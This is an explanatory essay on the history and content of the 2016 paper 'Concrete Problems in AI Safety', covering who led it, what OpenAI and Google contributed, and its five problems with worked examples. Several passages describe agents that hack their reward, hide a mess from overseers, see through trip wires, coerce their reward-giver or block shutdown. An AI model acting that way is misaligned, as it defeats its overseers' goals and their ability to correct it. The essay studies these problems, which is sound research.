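# Who produced Concrete Problems in AI Safety, and what OpenAI contributed

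## The paper, its six authors and the question of credit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is a research paper about accidents in machine learning systems. Its six authors posted it on arXiv, a public server for papers not yet peer reviewed, on 21 June 2016 and revised it on 25 July. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system. A later re-examination, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), quotes their fuller definition, in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, which the six authors list as a neighbouring topic along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy.

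The paper is partly a survey, drawing on 170 earlier works by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, and partly a research programme. It reports no experiments. For each of five problems, the authors review earlier work, suggest approaches, and propose experiments that a machine learning researcher could have tried in 2016.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The authors sort the problems by where in the design process things went wrong and illustrate them with a robot that cleans an office.

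Two of the problems arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Negative side effects are harms to parts of the environment that the objective leaves out, such as when the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but no one could foresee and set a penalty for every breakable thing in an office. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make new ones to clean up.

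Scalable oversight ("scalable supervision" in the abstract) concerns an objective that may be right but takes too much time and effort to evaluate often. The true test of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no user can do that for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, which would miss a mess under the rug.

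The remaining two problems concern how a system learns. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying anything catastrophic. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors may confidently use harsh materials in an office or wash the office pets with soap.

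This three-way grouping is loose. The abstract places distributional shift under undesirable behaviour during the learning process, although the harm usually comes afterwards, when the trained system encounters something unfamiliar. As with unsafe exploration, the system may behave badly even when its objective is sound. Problems in one category can also worsen those in another. Amodei and colleagues point out that relying on signals that are easy to obtain makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because a thorough evaluation might have penalised the broken vase that a simpler one omits.

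"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes mostly small experiments. For side effects, it suggests a toy world in which an agent has to move a block among vases without being told to avoid them. The layout changes at random in every episode so that the agent cannot memorise one safe route. For reward hacking, it suggests more realistic versions of the "delusion box", an addition to an RL environment that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and so appear to receive high reward. The most specific proposal is for scalable oversight. An agent learns a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while seeing its reward on only a random 10% of episodes, and the experimenter checks whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it always saw the reward. The next steps are Atari games and then tasks with a much more complex reward, which a human might supply directly.

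For safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a suite of environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, physical and abstract, that could become a common benchmark for the field. For distributional shift, it proposes training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech, where it may make mistakes but should detect when it is likely to be making them. The authors thought success in the pole-balancing task was quite likely, but that fully solving reward hacking would be very difficult.

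*Concrete Problems* reports no results, which makes credit harder to assign. An experimental paper leaves code, data and a computing bill, which can help a historian work out whose machines ran the experiments. *Concrete Problems* contributes a selection of problems, examples and prose, which leave much less evidence of who supplied what.

### The authors and their institutions in June 2016

The title page gives each author a single institution. A mark beside the names of Amodei and Olah denotes equal contribution.

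| Author | Affiliation printed on the paper | Equal first contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Yes |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | |

Google Brain was Google's deep-learning research team. It began in 2011 as a part-time collaboration between Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Stanford professor Andrew Ng, and by 2016 it was large and well known. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, it was part of Google's Machine Intelligence research organisation. Google released the team's machine learning library, TensorFlow, as open-source software in November 2015. The first members of a 12-month residency for early-career researchers were due to start in June 2016, the month of the paper. DeepMind, the London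 laboratory that Google also owned, was separate until Google merged the two in April 2023.

OpenAI was half a year old when Concrete Problems in AI Safety appeared. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Schulman was one of seven founding members besides Sutskever and Brockman. Amodei, Olah and Christiano do not appear in the announcement. Funders had committed $1 billion, but the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, so that figure is a poor guide to the resources OpenAI could give any project in the spring of 2016.

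In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever also promised that staff would publish their work and collaborate freely across institutions. They wrote only briefly about safety, warning that human-level AI could do immense damage to society if people built or used it incorrectly, but they did not list any research problems. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", whereas OpenAI's current page has only "as possible". The difference is slight, but it is a reason to prefer copies from the time over an institution's current website.

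The main dates between the announcement and the revised paper are few.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding |
| 13 June 2016 | Access date in the paper's bibliography for Christiano's blog, *AI Control* |
| 21 June 2016 | The authors post the paper; OpenAI announces it on its website |
| 22 June 2016 | Date on Google's own announcement, by Olah |
| 25 July 2016 | The authors post a revised version |

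The entry for 13 June suggests that the authors were still working on the text, or at least its references, about a week before they released it. The one-day gap between the two companies' announcements probably means little, since each company presented the paper as that day's news.

### What OpenAI could have added

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed OpenAI beside only one of its six authors' names, though several of the six later worked there. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the organisation, appointed one of them, Christiano, to its board, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a former employee of the company. Readers who find the paper through such news may well take it for an early OpenAI document.

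The founding of OpenAI could have affected the paper's framing, its reception and the follow-up work. The framing includes how the authors defined the safety problem, whom they wrote for and which examples they relied on, and OpenAI could have influenced these only before the text was posted. It could have affected the reception because a new laboratory with well-known backers was able to draw attention to a paper that might otherwise have stayed among specialists. It could have affected the follow-up work by hiring researchers and giving them time and computers for the experiments that the paper only proposed. Strong evidence for one of these effects does little to support the others. For example, a laboratory could fund years of later research on a problem without having had any part in choosing it.

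An institution can contribute to research through staff time, ideas, money, comments on drafts, publicity, hiring or later experiments, and each leaves a different kind of record. Money tends to appear in the acknowledgements and ideas sometimes in the footnotes, but a conversation that changed an author's mind may survive only in someone's memory. A statement from 2016 about who supported the work therefore deserves more weight than a recollection from years later, which usually deserves more than an argument about what must have happened.

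OpenAI contributed an author to the paper, because Schulman worked there. Its counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without OpenAI, may have been smaller. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Schulman would presumably have been doing research somewhere else in 2016, and he might have joined the paper from there.

### Why a printed affiliation is weak evidence

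Each affiliation in the table of authors records the institution that an author gave at one date, near the end of the work. It doesn't show where an idea arose, who paid for the author's time or how much time the author spent. The affiliations are therefore a poor basis for dividing credit, which would give Google half and OpenAI a sixth.

Christiano is the clearest example. The paper lists him at UC Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student, according to *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California*, a record of a conversation with him that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published in May 2015. The affiliation may therefore show where he studied, not who employed him. The acknowledgements state that a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported him, and that he did a minority of his work as a contractor for another organisation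 and at OpenAI. Some of the work that a reader would credit to Berkeley therefore took place at OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper makes Christiano's position even odder. In *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), a post credited to Christiano and Brockman, they write that "we", along with researchers from Berkeley and Stanford, are co-authors. Christiano is the only Berkeley author on the paper's title page, so he counts himself among the outside collaborators in a post where he speaks for OpenAI. Probably nobody thought about this at the time, but it shows how little the people involved relied on affiliation labels to keep track of who belonged where.

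A Google affiliation can mislead as well. *Concrete Problems* lists Amodei under Google Brain, but some of the experience it draws on came from his previous job at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. In the discussion of distributional shift, the authors mention that one of them had found it helpful to train speech recognisers on many kinds of data, and they cite a 2015 paper from Amodei's time at Baidu, on which he was first author. They also say that informal writing by two of them inspired parts of the text, and a blog post doesn't list an affiliation.

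The label is more accurate for Schulman, since OpenAI had listed him as a founding member six months earlier, but it doesn't show which passages he wrote, or whether he took part on OpenAI's behalf or because the other authors knew and valued his work on RL. The field was small and the institutions had overlapping memberships, so an idea could pass through three of the four in a few conversations. Fortune (2015), reporting on the launch, described Sutskever as a former Google research scientist, and Pieter Abbeel, one of OpenAI's advisers, was a professor at Berkeley.

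There is better evidence on the narrower question of who led the project. Both equal first contributors were at Google Brain, and author order in machine learning usually reflects the amount of work. OpenAI also called the paper one "led by Google Brain researchers". This description carries some weight because OpenAI was a young laboratory with good reason to claim more of the credit, yet it gave the leading role to a competitor. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, likewise treated the agenda as Google Brain's, with co-authors from other institutions. She was in a good position to know, as the paper's acknowledgements thank her for detailed feedback.

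Google's account was more even-handed. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and did not say who had led it. Both companies may have been acting partly out of courtesy, since each was announcing joint work and hoped for more of it. But the two accounts are compatible, and together with the order of the authors they establish Google Brain's leadership about as securely as public documents can. They don't show how much OpenAI contributed, since "led by Google Brain" would be equally accurate whether OpenAI only lent one author's name or its staff argued over every section.

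## How the paper was written at Google Brain

Amodei and Olah had neighbouring desks at Google Brain, and the paper began with the two of them. The fullest account of its origins is *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that both men helped to start after they left OpenAI. The recording is undated, but one speaker looks back on a 2023 visit to the White House, so it was made roughly seven years or more after the paper appeared. The transcript does not name the speakers, so readers must infer from the content who is talking.

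### From a list of problems to six authors

In the conversation, a colleague who had joined OpenAI in 2016 asked for the story behind *Concrete Problems*. Amodei replied that Olah knew it, then gave his own version. He had been putting off another project at Google that he could no longer remember when he and Olah decided to write down the open problems in AI safety. They wanted to tie the subject to the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed it in abstract terms.

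The next speaker is almost certainly Olah, because Amodei had just pointed to him and he talks about colleagues at Brain. He remembered the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many already in the literature, and then find credible authors at several institutions. He also spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing.

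Both versions can be true. Amodei was describing how the list started, and Olah was describing what it took to turn it into a paper that other people would put their names to.

Amodei's statements from nearer the time are plainer. In a talk on the paper soon after its release, while he still worked at Google Brain, he said he had got together with collaborators from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI in the previous few months. In an interview published by Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Amodei named Olah as his main co-author and said all the authors had found they shared the same general perspective. (The transcript seems to place Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI, but this is almost certainly a transcriber's error in a spoken list and isn't evidence of either man's affiliation.) A year after the paper, in *Dario Amodei on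 OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin (2017) that the six had each thought a little about the problem and decided to write their ideas down together.

Amodei did not mention a search for credible names on any of these occasions, but an author promoting a paper has little reason to describe its author list as a tactic. Olah's remark therefore rests on memory, though it fits the title page, which lists six people from four institutions. If he remembered correctly, OpenAI's name helped the paper somewhat regardless of what Schulman wrote, because each additional institution made the subject look less like one group's side interest. Neither man explained who invited Schulman or whether OpenAI had anything to do with it.

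Several of the authors already had personal or professional connections. Olah was 19 when he first met Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher, on a visit to the Bay Area. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote on 22 June 2016 that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. He did not name them, but Amodei introduced himself in his talk as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Two researchers at Google could therefore have found co-authors at Berkeley and Stanford through people they knew, without any arrangement between the institutions.

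*Concrete Problems* was probably written in the first half of 2016. Amodei told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI in about July 2016, and a profile in Big Technology (2025) said he spent ten months at Google, so he would have arrived there around September 2015. One of Anthropic's co-founders, a former journalist, recalled trying to interview Amodei at a conference in 2015, and Amodei replied that he thought he was writing *Concrete Problems* when he was at Google. Taken literally, this exchange would move the start back to 2015, but Amodei's reply was offhand and came many years later, and "the last few months", said in mid-2016, is better evidence.

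### Why the authors wrote about accidents

Amodei traced his interest in safety to ordinary engineering failures. In the interview that Conn published, he told his interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that speech recognisers did very well with unaccented American speakers and a clean background, but terribly with accents or noise. He saw a worse case at Google, whose photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. The software had learned from too few pictures of people with dark skin, and it gave no sign that the input was unfamiliar. Big Technology dates his interest in safety to his time at Google. In his own 2016 account, which is probably more reliable, the interest began earlier and Google reinforced an impression he had already formed.

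When Amodei looked for earlier work, he found two largely unrelated bodies of writing. Machine learning researchers had studied several of the problems, but in scattered papers that often dealt with one application and predated the recent advances in neural networks. Outside the field, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about machines more intelligent than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but wanted to focus on the kinds of systems people were building or would soon build. He described the paper as an attempt at a middle ground, gathering the existing research in one place and adding an agenda.

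A year later, he told Wiblin more bluntly that he had not been happy with how the AI safety community phrased things. Its members discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, in terms of utility functions and incentives. He thought these discussions contained many unstated assumptions and gave researchers nothing to act on.

He also thought that researchers in his own field, machine learning, largely took AI safety to mean the fear that machines would turn malevolent and attack their creators. Even those who knew better worried that talking about safety would encourage that fear. He called this a silly state of affairs, since people can work on making systems more reliable without fearing them.

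Another Anthropic co-founder, probably the physicist Jared Kaplan, remembered a further obstacle. He had talked to Amodei about *Concrete Problems*, which thanks Kaplan by name. His impression was that the "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm and funding for the field had collapsed, had left researchers unwilling to voice large ambitions. Worrying about safety requires believing that AI could become powerful, so the same reluctance discouraged concern about safety. This is a newcomer's impression, recalled years later, but it helps explain the paper's sober tone.

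The word "accident" suited readers who would have dismissed a paper about hostile machines but could hardly object to one about preventing accidents. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as the result of faulty design, so the machine needs no intentions, good or bad. They add that the same issue arises in almost any engineering discipline.

In their introduction, the authors acknowledge that much of the public discussion had concerned extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They cite Bostrom's book, but argue that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios. They also cite critics who had found the scenarios too speculative, so sceptical readers see near the start that the authors are on their side. Near the end, the authors list related efforts, beginning with the engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems.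 The organisations that had worked on superintelligence appear in this list under the heading "Futurist Community". The authors credit one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with studying a few of the paper's topics, but at a more philosophical level.

Many of the examples of reward hacking come from existing systems. An advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular, until a brief burst of interest becomes permanent dominance. Researchers who used an evolutionary algorithm to design a timekeeping circuit got a radio instead, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. For distributional shift, the authors could also draw on their own work with speech recognition. For side effects, however, Concrete Problems in AI Safety relies almost entirely on invented cases, such as the robot and the vase. The authors explained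 that serious side effects require a complex environment, and few systems yet worked in one.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety based its case on three trends that anyone in the field could check, rather than on a forecast about superintelligence. Reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were growing more complex, and systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that only passes its output to a person can do little harm, whereas a system that controls an industrial process can cause damage before anyone can step in. This modest argument does not depend on predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

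### Problems for weak and strong systems

Amodei thought this approach still addressed the larger question. He told Wiblin that in *Concrete Problems* he had deliberately thought about what could go wrong conceptually, not about how powerful a system was. A wrong objective could mislead a simple agent in a video game, a household robot or an AGI. He based this approach on RL, a general method that covers anything from walking across a grid to playing Go. He wanted safety research to be as general, with researchers starting on weak systems and updating their techniques as the systems improved.

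Amodei used distributional shift as an example of a problem with short-term and long-term versions. The photo software was the short-term version, and the long-term version might be an AGI that learned in a simulation and then accidentally broke things in the real world. In his talk, he cited Andrew Ng, his former boss at Baidu, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei replied that people could and should study overpopulation on Earth, and that much of what they learned might one day apply to Mars.

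Concrete Problems in AI Safety discusses powerful systems mostly in conditional sentences. One defence it proposes against reward hacking is a "trip wire", a weakness that designers leave in deliberately so that they will know if the agent exploits it. It warns that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trap, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. It also warns that if a human supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or hurt that person. Neither warning has much to do with the cleaning robots of 2016. Readers worried about superintelligence could recognise their concern in these passages, which other readers could pass over.

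The approach assumes that problems with the same description in weak and strong systems will have related solutions, which nobody could test in 2016. An agent that breaks a vase and one that prevents people from switching it off may both be pursuing an incomplete objective, but a penalty that protects the vase might not stop an agent from blocking shutdown. Amodei partly accepted this objection. He told Wiblin that some dangers were almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. He preferred to begin with problems where experiments could show that a researcher was wrong.

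*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a discussion from the same month as Wiblin's interview, records his view that safety work should be worth doing as machine learning research even for someone who ignored the long term. The field would then gain something even if the lessons failed to carry over to stronger systems. This is a good reason for an individual researcher to take up such work, but it does not show that the work reduces long-term risk.

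In the Anthropic co-founders' conversation, the speaker who is probably Olah thought the paper had not held up that well as a list, because these were not really the right problems, but that it had been an important moment as an exercise in building consensus. Hindsight may have shaped this view, since it is easier to remember a paper as consensus-building once its list has aged. Still, persuasion was clearly part of the purpose well before that conversation. In 2017 Amodei, who had left Google by then, told Wiblin that he was using the paper to change the minds of colleagues at OpenAI who doubted that anyone could yet do concrete work on safety.

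### Google's time, comments and approval

Google employed three of the six authors, including both equal first contributors, so it presumably paid for most of the time that went into the paper. Concrete Problems in AI Safety specifies funding only for Christiano, and no public document gives anyone's hours. Google didn't necessarily commission the work. Amodei's story about avoiding another project suggests that he was free to choose what he worked on and chose this paper.

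The paper must have required little computing, since it reports no experiments. Amodei did say in his talk that "we" had begun experimenting with a toy version of semi-supervised RL, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. He did not say which authors were running these experiments or whose machines they were using.

Amodei and colleagues thank nine people for detailed feedback and suggestions and another 20 for helpful discussions and comments. The first group includes Greg Corrado, one of Google Brain's founders, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. The second includes Jeff Dean, Brain's other founder from within Google, and Quoc Le, a prominent researcher on the team. The most senior people at Brain had therefore discussed or read the work, and at least one had read it with some care.

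Olah apparently remembered having about 20 conversations at Brain, but at least a dozen of these 29 people worked elsewhere, some of them at OpenAI, so the list cannot include everyone he consulted. He probably sought agreement rather than corrections from many of his Brain colleagues. What the others contributed is mostly lost, but a footnote in the discussion of side effects thanks Greg Wayne, a researcher at DeepMind, for an idea, apparently the "reward autoencoder". Under this scheme an agent would act so that an observer could easily infer its goal, and actions with many side effects might be penalised because they would obscure that goal.

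Google clearly approved of publication. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ends its acknowledgements by thanking the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for "encouraging us to publish this work". Olah announced the paper on the company's research blog, and Google lists it among its publications. The paper's framing may have made approval easier. It argues in its conclusion that even small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems, a risk that a company selling such systems has good reason to take seriously. But no one involved has described how Google reviewed the text or who gave permission.

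In the co-founders' conversation, neither Olah nor Amodei mentioned an opponent, a delay or a passage that someone at Google wanted removed. Olah did canvass 20 colleagues for support, which could be a sign of resistance because it suggests he wasn't certain of having that support. In an interview with Baum that Conn published in August 2016, Amodei said he had not met anyone who thought researchers should ignore safety and simply make AI more capable. But the question was about AI researchers in general, and although Amodei had already left for OpenAI by the time the interview was published, he hoped to go on collaborating with Google, so he had some reason to be polite. Big Technology's profile describes his months at Google as a "large-company morass" but doesn't connect that to the paper. Private objections may well have existed, but these accounts contain no direct evidence of them.

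The evidence about Google's press office is even weaker. The former journalist who remembered approaching Amodei in 2015 said that "Google PR" had told him something about reading all of Amodei's research papers, but the sentence then breaks off. A second machine transcript, Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, is no clearer. At most, the remark suggests that the press office set conditions for an interview, and it does not concern the contents of *Concrete Problems*.

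## Where the ideas behind the five problems came from

The six authors did not claim to have discovered any of the five problems. They wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, which they reviewed at some length. Much less had been written about side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, scalable oversight, so they treated those more tentatively. The work on distributional shift draws on statistics and econometrics going back to the 1940s, reward hacking on a few theorists' studies of hypothetical agents, and scalable oversight largely on a doctoral student's blog.

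The authors credit two informal sources, Christiano's blog *AI Control* and an essay by Steinhardt, with inspiring parts of the paper, and readers can check how both overlap with the finished text. The bibliography isn't always a guide to where the ideas came from, because it lists what the authors had read or wanted readers to read.

### Steinhardt's essay

Steinhardt's essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, is dated 24 June 2015 in its web address, almost exactly a year before *Concrete Problems* and more than five months before OpenAI's launch. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was writing for other researchers. He asked whether AI needs as much care as engineers give a bridge, and whether it needs more. He thought machine learning already fell short of the ordinary engineering standard, and that highly capable systems would probably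 need extra precautions in the long term.

His complaints about ordinary engineering resemble an early version of the paper's section on distributional shift. He wrote that trained models are opaque, hard to divide into parts that engineers can check separately, and fragile. In one case he cited, a program for picking out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% on another that looked much the same. Researchers knew that a model would work on data like its training data, but they had few practical ways to predict whether it would work on other data.

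Among the long-term risks, Steinhardt listed "mis-optimization", in which a powerful system pursues too narrow a goal and harms people along the way. He explained that such a goal might go uncorrected because a system can notice it has learned false facts when its predictions fail, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. People can't simply supply the right values, because they are often wrong about what they value. Steinhardt concluded that learning values is at most a "weakly supervised" problem, meaning the learner gets only partial or indirect evidence of the right answer. The problem of scalable oversight starts from a similar shortage of evidence.

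Much of the essay has no counterpart in the paper. Steinhardt discussed cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and mass unemployment, which *Concrete Problems* either lists as neighbouring topics or leaves out. He also limited his long-term discussion to risks that could affect a large part of the world's population, a threshold the paper does not use. The essay does not mention safe exploration.

Steinhardt's essay resembles *Concrete Problems* more in its approach than in its list of topics. Steinhardt said he did not want to be alarmist, and he favoured research that would make existing systems more usable as well as future ones safer. *Concrete Problems* cites the essay just after describing an accident, for the claim that accidents may matter particularly in AI. Amodei later explained the paper's engineering tone as a reaction to abstract talk about AGI. That tone had a precedent at Stanford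 in Steinhardt's essay, but Amodei may have arrived at it independently, through his own work on speech recognition.

Christiano and Percy Liang, Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor, both commented on a draft of the essay, and Steinhardt cited three of Christiano's posts. Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the paper's authors, were therefore already reading each other's work on AI safety at different universities a year before the paper appeared.

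### Christiano's blog

Christiano described his posts in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. They include "Approval directed agents", "The steering problem" and "Scalable AI control".

Christiano's post *Human in the counterfactual loop* is close in substance to the paper. He considered a machine that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or makes war. A person could approve every decision, but human time is expensive and human responses are slow. He suggested involving a person in each decision only with a small probability, and otherwise having the machine act on its prediction of what the person would have decided.

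A person who rarely steps in can think for longer each time, which reduces human error. Christiano made this point in a passage that survives in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of the post on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. His post and *Concrete Problems* both use as their standard a judgement that is too slow to make every time. In *Concrete Problems*, that judgement comes from a hypothetical user who spends a few hours inspecting the office.

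The post also gives an example of an objective that leaves something out. A machine that buys any asset it expects to be worth more tomorrow might buy a frozen asset, or make a purchase that causes ethical, political or legal trouble. Christiano added that these surprises become more extreme as the machine's range of actions grows. Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about side effects in complex environments, though they don't cite Christiano for it.

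Neither copy of the post is dated, but Christiano had a research project on the idea by mid-2015, so he had written down the central idea of scalable oversight before OpenAI existed. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the project's summary under the title "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The project was one of 37 in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Most of the 37 were due to start by September 2015, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

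The project summary mentions two difficulties: the machine might predict the person's decision wrongly and cause harm, and the person might be unable to judge decisions in very complex domains without help. The paper deals mainly with a simpler problem, in which a correct evaluation exists but takes too many resources to repeat. It does not explain who could evaluate a system that understands the task better than any person does. Christiano addressed that question in an interview that Kumar published three months after the paper, saying that human evaluators would enlist other AI systems and that each generation of machines would help people train the next.

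The two versions use "scalable" in slightly different senses. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite a 2015 text by Christiano for the argument that safety techniques must scale with intelligence, or a large gap will open between what people can achieve safely with machine learning and what they can achieve efficiently. In that sense, a scalable method keeps working as machines become more capable. In *Concrete Problems*, it mostly means one that keeps working when good evaluations are scarce, and researchers could test that on very simple machines in 2016.

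### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In a footnote to the section on scalable oversight, the authors say that their discussion of semi-supervised RL "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them, and link to it on Christiano's blog. No other passage in the paper acknowledges relying so heavily on the work of one of the six authors.

In semi-supervised RL, the agent sees its reward in only some episodes (attempts at a task), but the experimenter judges it by its true reward in all of them. An agent that behaved well only when it could see the reward would therefore score badly.

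Suppose an agent practises balancing a pole on a cart for 1,000 episodes and sees its reward on a random 100, the 10% used in a test that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes. The simplest method is to discard the other 900 and apply ordinary RL to the 100. The paper treats this as the baseline to beat. It is very slow, because the agent has to make about ten attempts for every one it can learn from. Yet the agent saw every movement of the cart and pole in the discarded episodes, and lacked only the reward.

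A reward predictor lets the agent also learn from the 900 unscored episodes. Suppose the agent earns a point for each moment the pole stays up and every episode lasts 50 moments. The 100 scored episodes then contain 5,000 examples of a situation and its reward, enough to learn that only an upright pole earns a point. The agent applies this rule to the 45,000 moments in the other episodes and adds up the points to estimate each episode's score. It can then learn from all 1,000 episodes, giving less weight to uncertain estimates.

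The agent can also use the unscored episodes to learn how the pole responds when the cart moves left or right, since this doesn't require scores. An agent that plans ahead with a model of its environment can therefore build that model from all 1,000 episodes.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety described a reward predictor as eminently feasible because many RL methods already contained something like one. It cited, for example, a paper that Schulman and others had written at Berkeley in June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch. It also cited 2014 work by Christian Daniel and others, who had studied a version of the idea with direct human feedback as the reward.

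However, a predictor trained on 100 episodes may be wrong about situations that didn't occur in them. If it predicts too high a reward for some odd position of the cart, the agent will learn to seek out that position, and limited oversight will have led to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues note this danger in their discussion of reward hacking, where they write that a learned reward function may have pathologically high values along at least one dimension. The danger matters little for a pole on a cart, but a learned judgement of whether an office is clean can go wrong in many more ways.

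They were most interested in a version in which the agent chooses when to see its reward. An agent learning the video game Space Invaders might ask for its reward when an enemy ship blows up and work out most of the scoring from a few answers. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it with even less effort. If the robot hid a mess under the rug, the user's reaction would no longer predict the real reward, and the robot would lose a useful signal. The authors hoped this would give an agent a reason to be open with its overseers.

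Another approach in the section, distant supervision, replaces scores for individual decisions with general hints. For example, a person might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. Concrete Problems in AI Safety cites several works from Stanford here, including a doctoral thesis and a student project. This fits Steinhardt's interest in weak supervision but doesn't prove that he wrote the passage.

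The influence of Christiano's essay is easier to establish than its date. The footnote gives only a web address, and the bibliography dates the blog as a whole to 2015. The authors last consulted the blog in June 2016, so Christiano could have written the essay at any time before then, including after OpenAI's launch. But the underlying idea of occasional human judgement goes back at least to his 2015 project.

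### Distributional shift and importance weighting

Section 7 of *Concrete Problems*, on distributional shift, is the most mathematical part of the paper. It uses p₀ for the distribution of inputs in training and p∗ for the distribution in use. It assumes that engineers have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p∗, so they can't just count the system's errors in use.

Training figures can be misleading. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 2% of unaccented recordings (type A) and 30% of accented ones (type B) wrong, and the mix of the two changes between training and use.

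| Input | Error rate | Share in training, p₀ | Share in use, p∗ | Weight, p∗/p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 10% | 1/9 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Average error | | 4.8% | 27.2% | |

With the training mix, the average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. With the mix found in actual use, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.2%. The recogniser has not changed, but its users get more than five times as many errors.

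Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each example x in proportion to p∗(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. In 1,000 labelled recordings with the training mix, the recogniser gets 18 of the 900 type A recordings and 30 of the 100 type B recordings wrong. Each type A error counts as one-ninth and each type B error as nine, so the weighted total is 2 + 270 = 272 errors in 1,000, or 27.2%. This gives the engineers the error rate in use without labelling any recordings from there. They can also retrain the recogniser with the same weights so that accented speech matters more.

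The method assumes "covariate shift", meaning that inputs become more or less common but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed it in 2000, in one of the two sources that Amodei and colleagues cite for the weights. They called the assumption very strong and pointed out that nobody can test it without labels from the new setting. If it is false, the system may fail without warning.

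Even when the assumption holds, the weights become useless if the two distributions barely overlap. Suppose that only one training recording in 1,000 has an accent, while 90% of recordings in use do. The weight on accented speech is then 0.9/0.001, or 900. A random sample of 1,000 training recordings has about a 37% chance of containing no accented speech, in which case the estimated error is about 0.2%, when the true figure is 27.2%. With exactly one accented recording, the estimate is still about 0.2% if the recogniser gets it right, but about 90% if the recogniser gets it wrong. The estimates would average out to roughly the right answer over many samples, but engineers usually have only one sample.

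Statisticians can express this loss by dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight. In the 90/10 case, 1,000 recordings provide about as much information as 123 ordinary ones. If only one of the 1,000 recordings is accented, they provide slightly more information than a single ordinary recording. If training includes no accented speech, p₀ is zero and there is nothing to reweight. Real recordings differ in accent, noise, microphone and much else, so poor overlap is a common problem.

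### What Stanford supplied

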